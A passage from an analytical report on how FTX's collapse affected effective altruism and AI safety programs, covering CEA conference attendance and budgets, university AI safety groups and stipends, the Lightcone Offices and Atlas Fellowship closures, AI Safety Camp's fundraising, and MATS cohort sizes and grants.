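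Li and colleagues counted 2,943 different people at EA Globals in 2025, up 28 percent from 2,294 in 2024. (The 2024 figure is lower than 2,870 because it counts each person once, even if they went to two conferences.) EAGx attendance rose 13 percent, from 2,866 to 3,238, although their table gives 20 percent. CEA also expanded its EA Summits, smaller events run by local groups, from three to nine, and their attendance rose from 409 to 1,095.

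Total spending hardly changed. CEA spent $21.8 million in 2025, but $1.3 million of that went to new responsibilities: an Oxford office building and the running costs of EA Funds. Li and colleagues credit the growth to more email marketing, the move to New York and a sharper focus, and say CEA did not lower its standards for admission. In 2024, CEA had chosen not to prioritise growth while it hired staff and cut costs, so its priorities, as well as its budget, may explain some of the earlier fall in attendance.

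### The dispute over low-value spending

When West asked the public for donations in late 2023, he gave three examples of what they might fund: a community organizer in Boston for $110,000, the extra travel grants, and the EA Forum, for which he gave no price. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who has often written about EA organizations, objected that the team running the Forum cost about $2 million a year. He thought the Forum was valuable but that most of its functions, including hosting criticism of powerful people, could be kept on $500,000.

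Sempere also made a broader argument about how organizations respond to cuts, using a hypothetical in which CEA had $15 million of valuable projects and $20 million of "cruft", projects that had made sense only when FTX money seemed unlimited. If Open Philanthropy reduced its funding by $5 million to make CEA drop some of the cruft, CEA could instead threaten to cut its better projects and ask the public for $5 million to save them. Sempere called this a "Washington monument strategy", after the idea that an agency facing cuts will close its most popular attraction first. He did not accuse CEA of doing this on purpose, but letting people go is hard, and avoiding it could have the same result. He advised against donating, so that CEA would have to shrink.

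CEA replied that the Forum did not need another $2 million, because existing donors would keep paying for most of it. It added that West's examples were not a complete list and that donors could ask for their money to go elsewhere. Sempere had said he would change his mind if CEA's budget and staff were no higher than before FTX's collapse. CEA responded that its budget had fallen by between $4.8 million and $5.8 million and that it still had 37 core staff. Those figures met his condition only because the comparison was with 2022, and CEA's spending was still more than three times its 2021 level.

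Later events support Sempere's view of the amount of waste, since much of what CEA paid for in 2023 was evidently not essential. CEA cut its spending by about another 20–25% in 2024 and reported only modest falls in participation in many of its programs. In 2025 it more than halved the staff time spent on the Forum, and use of the site stopped falling.

His account of why the waste persisted is less convincing. The cuts to travel grants fit it, since CEA cut something useful and then asked donors to pay for it. But CEA also cut catering, venues and recordings, which few people would call its most valuable work, and it let the Forum team shrink. CEA said it had too few people to look for savings, because its spending had grown by 264 percent between 2021 and 2023 while its staff had grown by only about 40 percent. The 2024 conferences partly support this explanation. CEA hired a production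 associate to negotiate directly with suppliers and do work it had been paying an outside company for, which helped lower the cost of EA Global. Dismissing staff, as Sempere suggested, could have made some of those savings harder to find.

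## University groups and retreats

University groups took up only 4 percent of CEA's 2023 budget. They were cheap because students did most of the work.

### From a reading group to a research mentor

In fall 2022, the Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment grew in three months from about 15 students reading papers together into two large organizations. They advertised an introductory course through friends and the mailing lists of advanced computer science and mathematics classes, and presented AI safety mainly as an interesting technical problem. More than 230 people applied and about 130 enrolled. The students met in 13 small groups for two hours a week and did the reading during meetings. Nearly all the discussion leaders had done AI safety research.

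About 60 people were still attending near the end of the term. The two groups also held two retreats for 85 people in total, including guests from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization. The organizers said several people left each retreat much more likely to pursue a career in AI safety, though intentions at the end of a retreat are weak evidence of what people later do. Another 20 students joined a program that paired them with research mentors. The program began in late October, so most of them did little research that term.

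The MIT group lost more of its participants than the Harvard group. It had no office and met in classrooms around campus, which its organizers considered a serious handicap. But it had also started later, and fewer groups of friends had signed up together, so the lack of an office may not explain the difference.

Few groups had more than a dozen organizers who each worked over ten hours a week. A typical new EA group had one or two organizers and ran a course on effective altruism that covered AI among other topics. These groups also led some people to AI safety. CEA's *Retrospective* on its fall 2022 program for new groups mentions a student who attended an AI bootcamp after hearing about it from an EA group. At another university, two people who had taken the course were starting an AI safety hub with one of the organizers.

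### Who paid for the groups

Open Philanthropy's fellowship paid for organizers' time and group retreats, but offices usually needed a separate grant. CEA paid campus organizers through its own programs until 2022, when it handed that job to Open Philanthropy and kept responsibility for new groups. Its University Group Accelerator Program gave those groups' organizers a mentor, training and usually a stipend. CEA also made 120 small grants for expenses to 91 groups between August 2022 and June 2023, totaling $329,809, or about $3,600 per group.

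The funders' combined payments can't be calculated for each year because Open Philanthropy's total for its fellowship covers 2022 to 2024 together, and there is no published yearly total for the EAIF's grants to student groups. For 2023, CEA budgeted $6.9 million for its work with groups, including $1.26 million for university groups and $4.5 million for groups outside universities. CEA did not say how much of that year's underspending came from groups, and there is no matching figure for 2022.

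### Fewer stipends for new organizers

The accelerator program is better documented, and it was clearly cut back. Pijpers, McCurdy and McKinnon (2023) wrote in *What Has the CEA Uni Groups Team Been Up To?* that, because there was less funding, CEA had raised its bar for organizers and was turning away some people it would have liked to support.

After fall 2022, CEA also stopped accepting experienced organizers into the program and sent them to a new Organizer Support Program, which offered mentoring but no stipend.

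| Round | Accelerator groups | Accelerator organizers | Stipends | Support Program groups | Support Program organizers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall 2022 | 63 | 112 | 104 | Not yet running at scale | Not yet running at scale |
| Spring 2023 | 26–27 | 33–42 | 33 | 57 | 70 |
| Fall 2023 | 29 | 43 | 36 | 52 | 68 |

(The ranges for spring 2023 are there because CEA gave slightly different figures in February and September.)

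*How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* concluded that the change of rules ruled out a before-and-after comparison. But CEA estimated that perhaps 20 percent of the fall 2022 organizers were experienced, which allows a rough comparison. Excluding them leaves about 90 new organizers, compared with 43 a year later, a drop of about half even after allowing for the new rule.

CEA accepted 43 of 85 applicants to the accelerator in fall 2023. It didn't publish the number of applications for fall 2022, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop in participants came from the budget and how much from lower demand. The higher bar could explain most of the drop if CEA had rejected hardly anyone in 2022, but if it had rejected many people then too, fewer students must have been applying by 2023.

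Across both programs, CEA mentored 111 organizers in fall 2023, compared with 112 in fall 2022. But the number of stipends fell by about two-thirds, and mentoring in the Organizer Support Program could end after three weeks. Some organizers who lost a CEA stipend could have applied to Open Philanthropy instead, though it is unknown how many did.

Losing this support would not have closed most groups. CEA asked the 112 organizers in the fall 2022 accelerator what they would have done without it, and 20 answered. Ten said their semester would have looked much the same, six said they would not have run a course, and three said they would not have been organizers at all. Because so few answered and all of them had been accepted, the answers may not apply to the people CEA rejected in 2023.

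### Harvard and MIT after 2022

By contrast, the two groups in Cambridge, Massachusetts, at Harvard and MIT, got new office funding in 2023. The Harvard group had already received $250,000 for an office in 2022. In February 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended $143,751 for an office for the MIT group, and it then added $151,678 for Harvard's lease. Both grants went to the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, a nonprofit that supports the two groups. Open Philanthropy gave the nonprofit another $387,741 that year for outreach and teaching, some of it for the groups.

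Much larger grants followed. Good Ventures recorded $550,000 for the Harvard group in November 2023 (*Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*) and $612,470 for the MIT group a month later, a total of $1.16 million. In October 2024 it recorded a joint grant of $1.17 million for the running costs of both groups. If each round paid for about a year, the groups' funding rose sharply after FTX collapsed and then stayed level.

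Participation also held up. The Harvard Crimson reported in March 2023 that the Harvard group, now called the AI Safety Student Team (AISST), had 35 members and about 50 other students in its course. That fits AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*, which describes a normal semester as having more than a hundred applicants, about half of them accepted. The group still had its office and was recruiting for spring 2026. By then MIT AI Alignment reported more than 300 active members and had an office open 24 hours a day.

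A funder would be least likely to cut the Harvard and MIT groups, since they had close ties to AI companies and to Open Philanthropy, whose staff had attended their retreats. Their funding shows that Open Philanthropy could raise its bar and still spend more on groups it rated highly. There are no comparable budgets for AI safety groups at Stanford, Oxford or Cambridge, or for the many small groups that were more likely to fall below the bar.

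### Retreats and short workshops

Retreats continued in 2023, although they were an obvious place to save money. In *Apply to HAIST/MAIA’s AI Governance Workshop in DC (Feb 17-20)*, Phosphorous, Davies and colleagues (2023) advertised the Harvard and MIT groups' three-day workshop on AI governance in Washington that February. At the end of the year, Open Philanthropy paid $66,950 for a workshop for people running AI safety groups, and in 2024 it paid $78,000 for another.

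CEA held a retreat for 38 organizers from its fall 2022 accelerator program, and a summit for more experienced organizers in May 2023. Attendees rated the summit 7.7 out of 10, lower than similar events. CEA still thought it was worthwhile, partly because it led to a workshop for AI safety organizers. CEA dropped its regular winter retreat and its summer internship at the end of 2024. The Uni Groups Team (2024) said in *Uni Groups Team's Quick takes* that both were fairly valuable but did less than other projects to help organizers run better groups.

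The Global Challenges Project runs three-day workshops for students. Good Ventures records a grant to the project of $687,589 in March 2023, and Open Philanthropy gave it $441,000 in March 2024 and $496,000 in November 2024. If each grant lasted until the next, the project's budget hardly changed, going from about $57,000 a month to about $55,000 a month in March 2024.

Its use of the money changed more. The 2023 grant was for EA community building, including a summer program for group leaders. Both 2024 grants were for student workshops on the risks from AI and biotechnology.

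The Global Challenges Project (2024) planned six workshops for 2025, in places including Boston, Oxford and Berkeley. Students paid $35, which covered meals and lodging, and those who could not otherwise attend could ask for travel support. If the November 2024 grant paid for all six, each cost about $83,000. There is no comparable public count of its workshops for 2022 or 2023.

The people running the workshops eventually took other jobs, and Kairos took over the project and paused the workshops until spring 2026. The pause was not due to a lack of money. Kairos estimated that the workshops cost about as much per participant as its online research mentoring program.

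### FTX's reputation on campus

Students might also have stayed away because of what they had read about effective altruism. In May 2023 CEA asked university organizers how worried they were about their group's reputation on campus, and the average was 3.8 out of 10. Only two organizers mentioned FTX, and both said they had seen no effect, though one thought that might change in the fall.

CEA did not include the number of organizers who answered in its summary of the survey. Groups that had already shut down could not reply, and neither could students who had decided against starting one. The May survey was also early, since the first big recruiting season after the collapse was still to come.

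A separate survey, by the research organization Rethink Priorities, avoided some of these problems by interviewing students who did not run groups. Of the 233 who had come across effective altruism, 13 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried, according to *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?*. But the interviewers asked what effective altruism was and where students had heard of it, so a student could have thought less of it because of FTX without saying so. Groups also depend on the few students who look into the subject closely, and those students were more likely to learn about the scandal.

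Organizers' later accounts are mixed. At one university's club fair, about 200 people came to talk to the EA group and only one came to attack it. The same group then lost a joint event because another club's members objected to effective altruism, though the club did not explain why. These accounts suggest that FTX caused some trouble for EA groups but was rarely the first thing students thought of.

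### From EA groups to AI safety groups

About 291 people finished an introductory EA course at university groups in the Netherlands in 2022, and about 212 did in 2023, a fall of 27 percent. Organizers described far less interest in EA programs and a lot of interest in AI safety ones. The count leaves out AI safety courses, so any students who took one instead of the EA course contributed to the fall, even though they may have added to AI safety recruitment.

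The scandal cannot be the only reason for this shift. Bergal and Zabel were already looking for more AI safety groups in August 2022, three months before FTX collapsed. Public interest in AI also grew quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, the same month FTX went bankrupt. A student who chose an AI safety group over an EA group in 2023 could have been avoiding effective altruism or have become interested in AI.

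The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) admitted a few AI safety groups to its Organizer Support Program in fall 2023. It also considered a separate track for them, but worried about how that would fit with its name.

Open Philanthropy separated its funding for EA and AI safety university groups at the end of 2024. EA groups would have to apply to CEA, while AI safety groups could keep applying to Open Philanthropy (Rose, 2024, *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding*). Open Philanthropy also stopped offering new stipends to undergraduates in either kind of group, but continued to pay for group expenses, graduate students and full-time organizers who were not students.

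Rose did not cite a shortage of money as the reason. In Open Philanthropy's surveys, organizers said that stipends helped them work longer and more effectively, and some said they could not have organized without one. But organizers also said that other students often disapproved of the payments, or that they themselves avoided mentioning the money. Rose called the decision hard. Pay may already have been falling. By then, undergraduates in the United States typically got $21 to $27 an hour, and a commenter noted that Open Philanthropy had earlier listed somewhat higher pay on its website.

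Habryka, of the LTFF, objected that if stipends were cost-effective, dropping them to look frugal would waste money. He added that organizers would find it awkward to explain why a movement devoted to cost-effectiveness had given up something that worked because it looked odd. Another commenter replied that Open Philanthropy had shown only that paid students did more, not that the extra work was worth the cost, and that pay could weaken a group's appeal to students' altruism, which was the group's purpose. A third wanted to keep stipends for students who needed them, since otherwise the experience would go to those who could afford to work for nothing. This last concern is the most relevant to who enters the field, but Open Philanthropy published no figures on how many organizers stopped.

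### Student groups in 2025 and 2026

When Kairos took over the AI safety groups that Open Philanthropy had been funding, it said it would fund each one at similar levels. In 2026 Kairos reported that Pathfinder, its program for organizers, had grown from 15 people a semester to more than 100. Some of that growth came from the groups it had taken over. Kairos had also raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work, including groups and training programs. It expected to hold six workshops of about 30 people each between June and November.

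Other groups were growing too. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative accepted more than 150 people into its courses in 2025–26. It had 50 to 100 active members, and more than 15 of them went on to paid fellowships or jobs.

Coverage was still patchy. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which Kairos funds to find students willing to start groups, counted groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities in 2026. Its list of priority universities includes nine where Open Philanthropy had supported a student group between 2022 and 2024, among them Duke, Pennsylvania and Vanderbilt. Some of those were probably EA groups. But the list also includes the University of Southern California, where students had started an AI safety group in fall 2022. That group seems to have lapsed, possibly because its founders graduated.

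## Programs and spaces that closed or nearly closed, and the reasons they gave

Student groups can lapse without an announcement, but organizers of larger programs more often explain why they are closing. The Lightcone Offices, a shared workspace in Berkeley, closed in March 2023 because its organizers had lost faith in the community it served. The Atlas Fellowship, a summer program for high school students, began winding down that November, partly for financial reasons. AI Safety Camp ran out of money for salaries in June 2023 but continued.

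### The Lightcone Offices

Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. In August 2021 it opened an office for people working on existential risk, effective altruism and rationality, a related movement to improve how people think. Habryka, the LTFF manager, headed Lightcone, and Ben Pace helped run the office.

*Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023) lists monthly costs of $70,000 for rent, about $35,000 for food and drink, and about $5,000 for contractors, or $110,000 in all. With staff time, the office cost about $1.4 million a year. Habryka and Pace estimated that 500 to 600 people had used it, including guests and people who came only for parties. Just over 100 had more or less permanent access, so the office cost roughly $1,100 a month for each of them.

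FAR.AI, AI Impacts and Encultured had their main office there, and SERI MATS participants also worked there. Before the closure, Pace interviewed the leaders of the three organizations and 13 other people. He thought closing on 24 March would give them time to make new plans and not interrupt any SERI MATS mentoring.

Lightcone could have saved money without closing the office. It had started in a WeWork and kept its lease flexible, so it paid about one and a half times the rent it needed to. A normal lease would have saved about $23,000 a month. Lightcone had also planned to move the office to the Rose Garden Inn, a run-down Berkeley hotel that it had bought with a loan of about $16 million from Jaan Tallinn. Habryka dropped that plan because he wanted a clean break.

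FTX's collapse hurt Lightcone. Its main funders had been Open Philanthropy and SFF, but the Future Fund had also given it a lot in 2022, and by June 2023 Lightcone was publicly seeking donations. Closing saved $1.4 million a year, which must have helped. But neither Habryka nor Pace gave a lack of money as a reason for closing, and Habryka had written down most of his doubts in October 2022, a month before FTX collapsed. He had no budget crisis to disguise at that point, which makes his account more believable than most.

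### The argument that growing the community does harm

Habryka had assumed that the people working on effective altruism, rationality and AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend) were roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems, so helping them work faster was one of the most useful things he could do. If that assumption was wrong, an office that helped nearly all of them would also help those who were making things worse. By January 2023 he thought it likely enough to be wrong that he could not justify spending so much on projects that "pretty indiscriminately grow and accelerate the things around us".

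Much of Habryka's doubt came from the history of AI companies. People worried about AI risk had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the community might have sped up the technology it feared. Warnings about powerful AI seemed to have made people more eager to build it. Alignment researchers had also helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. He thought this method had made AI easier to sell and drawn in investment, and that it could make an unsafe model look safe.

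The FTX fraud added to these doubts. Habryka thought it came from habits common in the community, such as a loose attitude to honesty and a readiness to justify aggressive plans by the good they were supposed to do.

Habryka and Pace also disliked how the boom had changed recruitment. Pace wrote that many of the newer people were looking for an interesting, well-paid job among pleasant colleagues, or had noticed how freely funders were giving out money. One person he interviewed said they often could not tell whether newcomers were interested in the research or trying to work out how to get rewarded. Pace partly blamed his own admissions policy, which over the previous year had relied heavily on people's standing in the community, including whether their organizations had major funding from Open Philanthropy or FTX. Habryka regretted giving in to pressure to keep out people who were interesting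 but slightly awkward.

Pace also had practical reasons. Running two sites took too much of the team's time, and once the team had promised people desks, it had little room to experiment with the office. He would have preferred to get to know SERI MATS participants at a four-day workshop and then invest in the best of them, instead of hosting everyone for two and a half months. He had also seen few new projects start at the office, except between people who already had a long history together.

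Readers disagreed with several parts of the argument. Habryka had written that a substantial fraction of alignment researchers were mainly trying to make the field look legitimate, but one reader put that fraction at only 10 to 20 percent. A DeepMind researcher said some of the work there did have this aim, defended it as worthwhile, and listed many other projects that tackled technical problems directly. A former SERI MATS participant said being around other researchers at the office had more than tripled their rate of learning.

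Another reader asked why Lightcone had not been choosier about whom it let in. Lightcone answered that it had set out to serve the whole EA community and could not decide alone who belonged to it. This is a good reason to change the office's purpose, but a weaker reason to think that offices do harm. Lightcone could have kept a smaller office for people whose work it respected, and it later did something close to that.

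Even if people worried about AI risk did speed up AI by helping to found the leading companies, it doesn't follow that giving an independent safety researcher a desk in 2023 would speed it up further. Habryka noted that the community attracts intelligent people who are open to strange ideas. Such people might be good at building AI anyway, which could explain part of the pattern. When someone asked how large the effect was, he gave only about a 3 percent chance that people close to the rationality movement had brought advanced AI forward by more than ten years. He also wondered whether he was inventing reasons to dislike a community that had become more professional and less like the one he had joined.

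Even so, the argument matters for judging the 2023 cuts. If some newcomers go on to speed up dangerous AI, having fewer newcomers is not necessarily a loss. One reader who was more optimistic about AI drew the opposite conclusion from the same history, arguing that if alignment turns out to be fairly easy, the community's large influence on AI has probably been good. The disagreement depends on what participants do later and how dangerous AI is, so counting participants cannot settle it.

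The closure may have removed fewer desks than the number of users suggests. One reader understood that the organizations based there had raised money for a new office within a few weeks, from the same funders as Lightcone. Lightcone turned the Rose Garden Inn into Lighthaven, which mostly hosts paid events and programs and has 10 to 20 permanent residents, including Lightcone's own team. When someone asked in early 2025 how Lighthaven differed from the office that Habryka had thought might be harmful, Lightcone replied that charging people made them less inclined to flatter their hosts. It added that the team had never decided that in-person spaces were unimportant, but regretted the community it had first invested in.

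### The Atlas Fellowship

The Atlas Fellowship brought talented high school students from around the world to California in the summer, taught them ways of thinking about problems, and gave them scholarships and money for projects. According to the EA Forum's page *Atlas Fellowship*, it had received $5 million from Open Philanthropy and another $5 million from the Future Fund by July 2022.

Atlas's scholarships were controversial. In February 2023 a forum user asked why 100 high school students needed $50,000 each from Open Philanthropy, and the question drew 89 comments. In April Atlas advertised an 11-day program with scholarships of $10,000. For a class of 100, that would cut the total from $5 million to $1 million. Open Philanthropy gave Atlas $2 million that month, so Atlas still had a major funder after FTX collapsed, but a much smaller budget.

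In November 2023 Atlas announced that it was winding down. It gave three reasons: the funding landscape had changed, its programs had achieved less than expected, and some of its staff thought they could do more good by pursuing careers in AI safety.

These reasons probably influenced one another. Funders give less to a program with disappointing results, and staff are more likely to leave when they doubt that their program will be funded. Atlas might have closed eventually even if FTX had survived, but with a budget as large as in 2022 it might have spent another year or two trying to improve first.

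The closure may also have helped recruitment at first and hurt it later. Any staff who moved into AI safety added to the field almost at once. The students Atlas would have taught in 2024 were still in high school, and most would not have been looking for full-time research jobs by 2026. Any resulting loss of future researchers would not yet be visible in a count of people working in the field.

### How AI Safety Camp lost its funding

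FTX money had paid for some of AI Safety Camp's grants. After FTX went bankrupt, the camp's organizers froze $255,000 in case the estate demanded it back. In early 2023 they asked Open Philanthropy to replace the money, but it declined.

In June 2023, AI Safety Camp froze a year's worth of salary for three staff. The operations coordinator had to leave, and the other two, Remmelt Ellen and Linda Linsefors, ran the ninth edition as volunteers. The camp's remaining $99,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund was earmarked for participants' stipends, so it could not pay the organizers.

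The ninth edition of AI Safety Camp was nevertheless its largest up to then. It began with 130 participants in 26 projects, and a later count was 159 participants. The first eight editions had 251 participants in total, or about 31 each.

The camp could grow without paid staff because it had changed how it worked. Choosing participants had once taken the organizers more time than anything else, but now each project's research lead proposed the project, wrote questions for applicants and interviewed them. Participants worked online from their own time zones, often alongside a job or degree, so the camp needed no venue. It also did not depend on well-known researchers as mentors, since most research leads were less established.

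The camp had more participants in the year it ran out of money, but the lack of money probably affected quality more than numbers. Ellen and Linsefors rejected a third of the proposals for projects to restrict AI development and a fifth of the others, and said that as volunteers they could not select as carefully as they wanted. They also had less time to help research leads improve their plans.

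During the ninth edition, the organizers said they had spent their savings and would not run a tenth without funding. Even a minimal version required $28,000. A former participant gave €5,000, and five people pledged $7,000 through Manifund, a website where donors fund projects. The pledges would be returned if the appeal fell short.

AI Safety Camp's fundraiser on Manifund succeeded after Manifund's staff agreed to extend the deadline by two weeks. The camp later reported raising $65,500 on Manifund, $7,500 from other private donors and $30,000 from individuals whom SFF allows to make grants. The organizers also found enough money to cover their unpaid salaries. The tenth edition cost $189,000, of which $110,000 paid three organizers and $76,000 went to stipends for research leads and for participants in low-income countries.

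### Why other funders did not replace the money

FTX's collapse explains the camp's sudden budget shortfall but does not fully explain why no other large funder covered it.

Habryka had assessed the camp for the LTFF and recommended against a grant. He thought the fund's grants to earlier editions had been good, but that the research leads had become markedly weaker. He considered funding only the teams he was excited about, but found very few. The organizers gave other explanations too. There were fewer funders than before, an evaluator who had worked for both SFF and the LTFF was too busy to look at the camp again, and the organizers had spent little time explaining their views to funders. Open Philanthropy's programs mostly supported university courses or people selected for exceptional talent, while the camp deliberately accepted a wider range of people. Ellen had also publicly criticized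 Open Philanthropy for supporting AI companies, and thought this had not helped.

A critic on the EA Forum thought there was a more than 30 percent chance that funders had some good reason to refuse the camp funding. The critic argued that MATS had become more prestigious, so the camp was probably no longer attracting the best people. The camp's list of papers included only two from 2022 or later, and neither had appeared at a top conference. The critic also doubted Ellen's ability to tell good research from bad, because Ellen had promoted work that many people considered worthless.

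Linsefors replied that MATS had room for only a few people and was bound to overlook some good ones. Some people had gone from the camp to MATS, which supported her point that the camp could help people before selective programs recognized them. She added that the camp was valuable mostly for training people, so their later papers mattered more than those they wrote at the camp. The former participant who gave €5,000 worked at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and said there was a good chance he would never have entered the field without the camp. Six former camp participants worked at Apollo, including both cofounders.

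These careers show that the camp attracted some very capable people, but not how many of them needed it. The camp commissioned Arb Research to investigate, and Arb's preliminary estimate was one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 spent. Two former camp participants had founded Arb, but Arb gave the job to someone with no connection to the camp. Even if the estimate is right, it is an average across past editions, so it doesn't address Habryka's objection that later editions were worse.

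Both sides could be right. An inexpensive camp might be worth running even if most of its projects are weak, because a few participants go on to do valuable work. A grantmaker with little money could still prefer to support a stronger researcher. The camp might also have struggled to get its LTFF grant renewed in a normal year, so it is misleading to attribute the whole crisis to FTX.

### AI Safety Camp since 2024

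The camp has kept running but still raises money one edition at a time. Applications held steady at about 220 to 230 a year from 2022 to 2024, then rose to 405 for the tenth edition, so a lack of interest did not threaten the camp. Ellen and his colleagues argued in their appeal for the eleventh edition that keeping the program running cost less than rebuilding it after its organizers had taken other jobs.

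Funding had been unstable before. In the discussion of AI Safety Camp's appeal, Ellen recalled running two early editions on very little money and then receiving $120,000 from two funders in 2021. Austin Chen of Manifund worried about a vicious circle in which organizers leave for lack of funding and funders stay away because organizers have left. Linsefors was taking a break from organizing at the time but remained an adviser.

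The eleventh edition of AI Safety Camp ran online from January to April 2026. It accepted 19 of 31 research proposals and also supported 10 projects aimed at stopping or pausing AI development, twice as many as before. SFF offered to match donations of up to $110,000. The money was for stipends in low-income countries, teams' expenses and a $10,000 raise for the organizers.

AI Safety Camp asked for $126,000 to cover the basic costs of its twelfth edition, or $180,000 to also plan further ahead and hire another organizer. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) listed team applications as opening on 13 November 2026 and closing on 29 November, so the camp evidently went ahead with the edition. However, the LTFF, a possible source of money that funded earlier editions, is closing because its managers decided to step back.

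### How the three cases compare

| | Lightcone Offices | Atlas Fellowship | AI Safety Camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money lost | The Future Fund's support for Lightcone, though Lightcone did not blame this for the closure | The Future Fund as a donor, after a $5 million grant | $255,000 frozen, then no money for salaries |
| Stated reasons | Lost trust in the community; offices hard to improve | Changed funding, less impact than expected, staff leaving for AI safety | No funding |
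| People affected | 500–600 users, just over 100 of them with regular access | Future classes (about 100 students received the large scholarships) | Three staff; participants lost support but kept their places |
| What happened next | Lightcone opened Lighthaven for events and a few residents | The program closed | Editions continued, with the twelfth recruiting in late 2026 |

The camp had the clearest financial loss of the three, but it is the only one still running in much the same form, partly because its costs were low. The whole tenth edition cost less than two months of the Lightcone Offices, and two people willing to work unpaid could keep the camp going. Unpaid work could not have covered Lightcone's rent or Atlas students' scholarships. It is therefore hard to predict from the size of a cut whether a program will close without also knowing its monthly expenses and whether its staff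 can afford to stay.

### Other closures, by cause

Several other programs and forms of support ended or paused between 2022 and 2024. The Future Fund, which was a funder rather than a program, is the clearest case of a closure caused by a lack of money. Explanations for why programs ended or paused more often involve a decision by the people in charge.

| What ended or paused | Cause | Evidence |
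|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse, a set of spaces Lightcone leased | Choice | Lightcone let the leases end when it closed its offices |
| CEA's winter retreat and summer internship | Choice, possibly influenced by money | CEA thought other projects did more for organizers |
| Open Philanthropy's stipends for new undergraduate organizers | Choice | Rose cited students' disapproval of the payments, not a shortage of money |
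| Future of Humanity Institute, a research center at Oxford | Neither | Its faculty had frozen its hiring and fundraising since 2020, and it closed in April 2024 |

The institute was mainly a research center, but it also gave several former AI Safety Camp participants jobs, internships or scholarships. In January 2023 Pace had already named it, along with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for Applied Rationality, among organizations that had closed or lost support. He did not specify what had happened to each, so his remark is not enough to count all three as closures.

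It is hard to separate programs that closed for lack of money from those that closed by choice. CEA dropped its retreat and internship after two years of spending cuts, and an organization with plenty of money might have kept them. A smaller budget ordinarily forces staff to choose between good projects, but they will naturally explain the choice by saying which project is better.

Organizations also have reasons to favor one explanation over another. One asking for donations, as AI Safety Camp was, benefits from saying that money is the only obstacle. One closing for good may prefer to tell former donors that its staff have found something more useful to do. Lightcone's explanation is unusually well supported because Habryka and Pace published messages they had written for colleagues, some from before the crisis, while most organizations publish only the final announcement.

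Small programs are the most likely to close without a public notice. A student group that failed to get a stipend in 2023 might have had no staff to dismiss, lease to end or donors to inform, and its organizers could have just stopped booking a room. Closure notices therefore come mostly from organizations that were large enough to have an audience. Many of the groups most exposed to a higher funding bar were smaller than that.

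## Training program places, applicants and budgets

Mentored training programs keep better records than student groups because they count applicants and admissions. MATS has published the most data. In 2023 it admitted slightly more people than it had in the winter when FTX collapsed, but it could have used more money, and it later cut scholars' pay to fund more places.

### MATS cohorts from 2022 to 2026

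MATS's *Summer 2022* describes the program's first full-scale cohort, which had 31 scholars (now called fellows) and 7 mentors. MATS's *Winter 2023* lists 58 scholars and 17 mentors for the next cohort, in the winter of 2022–23. MATS closed applications for that cohort on 24 October 2022 and planned to begin online training on 7 November, four days before FTX filed for bankruptcy. Summer 2023 was therefore the first cohort that MATS chose after the collapse.

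461 people applied to the summer 2023 MATS program, according to *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023). MATS accepted 69 of them for a month of remote training, and 60 went on to eight weeks of research under 15 mentors. Most of the nine who left after training had worked with two mentors who had warned them that there would be a second round of selection.

In winter 2023-24, 429 people applied to MATS and 63 got research places. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* gives the number of mentors as 20 in one passage and 23 in another.

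| Cohort | Applicants | Research places | Mentors | Open Philanthropy grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | No figure | 31 | 7 | $1.01 million |
| Winter 2022–23 | No figure | 58 | 17 | $3.59 million, plus $245,000 for an extension in London |
| Summer 2023 | 461 | 60 | 15 | $1.67 million |
| Winter 2023–24 | 429 | 63 | 20 or 23 | Probably the $3.37 million awarded in November 2023 |
| Summer 2024 | 1,331, including some for the next winter | About 90 | 40 | At least $2.38 million, shared with the next winter |
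| Summer 2025 | No figure | 98 | 57 | No figure |
| Summer 2026 | 2,203 | 120 planned | 100 planned | No figure |

MATS grew only slightly in 2023. Places had nearly doubled between summer 2022 and the following winter, then rose by only two or three per cohort until summer 2024. MATS's *Paul "Lorxus" Rapoport*, a participant's profile, gives the figure of about 90 for summer 2024. MATS's *Summer 2025* and *Summer 2026* give the later cohort sizes.

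The rise in MATS applications since 2023 probably overstates the growth in interest, because starting an application now takes less work. In 2023 many mentors set demanding application tasks, and one asked applicants to spend about ten hours on an open research problem. MATS accepted that this would discourage some promising people. By 2026 applicants started with a general form, which took one or two hours for the autumn cohort.

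### Matching the grants to the cohorts

Open Philanthropy's support for MATS fell by 53 percent, from $3.59 million for the winter 2022–23 cohort to $1.67 million for the next summer's. It funded the program through several organizations. For the winter cohort, it gave $1,538,000 in November 2022 to AI Safety Support, a nonprofit that paid scholars' stipends, and also gave $2,047,268 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), another nonprofit that worked with MATS. Comparing the summer total with the AI Safety Support grant alone would wrongly suggest a small increase.

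The summer 2023 money also came in two parts. Open Philanthropy gave AI Safety Support $1,240,840, which it listed under community building, and BERI $428,942, which it listed under AI risk.

Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* (2023) records a $245,000 grant in April 2023 to a third organization, the London AI company Conjecture. The grant paid for a London extension of the winter 2022–23 cohort, not for the summer 2023 cohort.

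The November 2023 grants are harder to match to a cohort. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)* (2023) records $2,641,368 for BERI, and Open Philanthropy awarded about $733,000 more that month. The BERI record doesn't name a cohort. The most likely one is Winter 2023–24, because it began in January 2024 and Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) covers the next two cohorts.

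Dividing these totals by the number of places gives about $62,000 per scholar in winter 2022–23, $28,000 in summer 2023 and $54,000 in winter 2023–24. MATS is unlikely to have halved its costs per scholar and then nearly doubled them within a year. The figures also depend on other funders, the length of each program and the cost of extensions.

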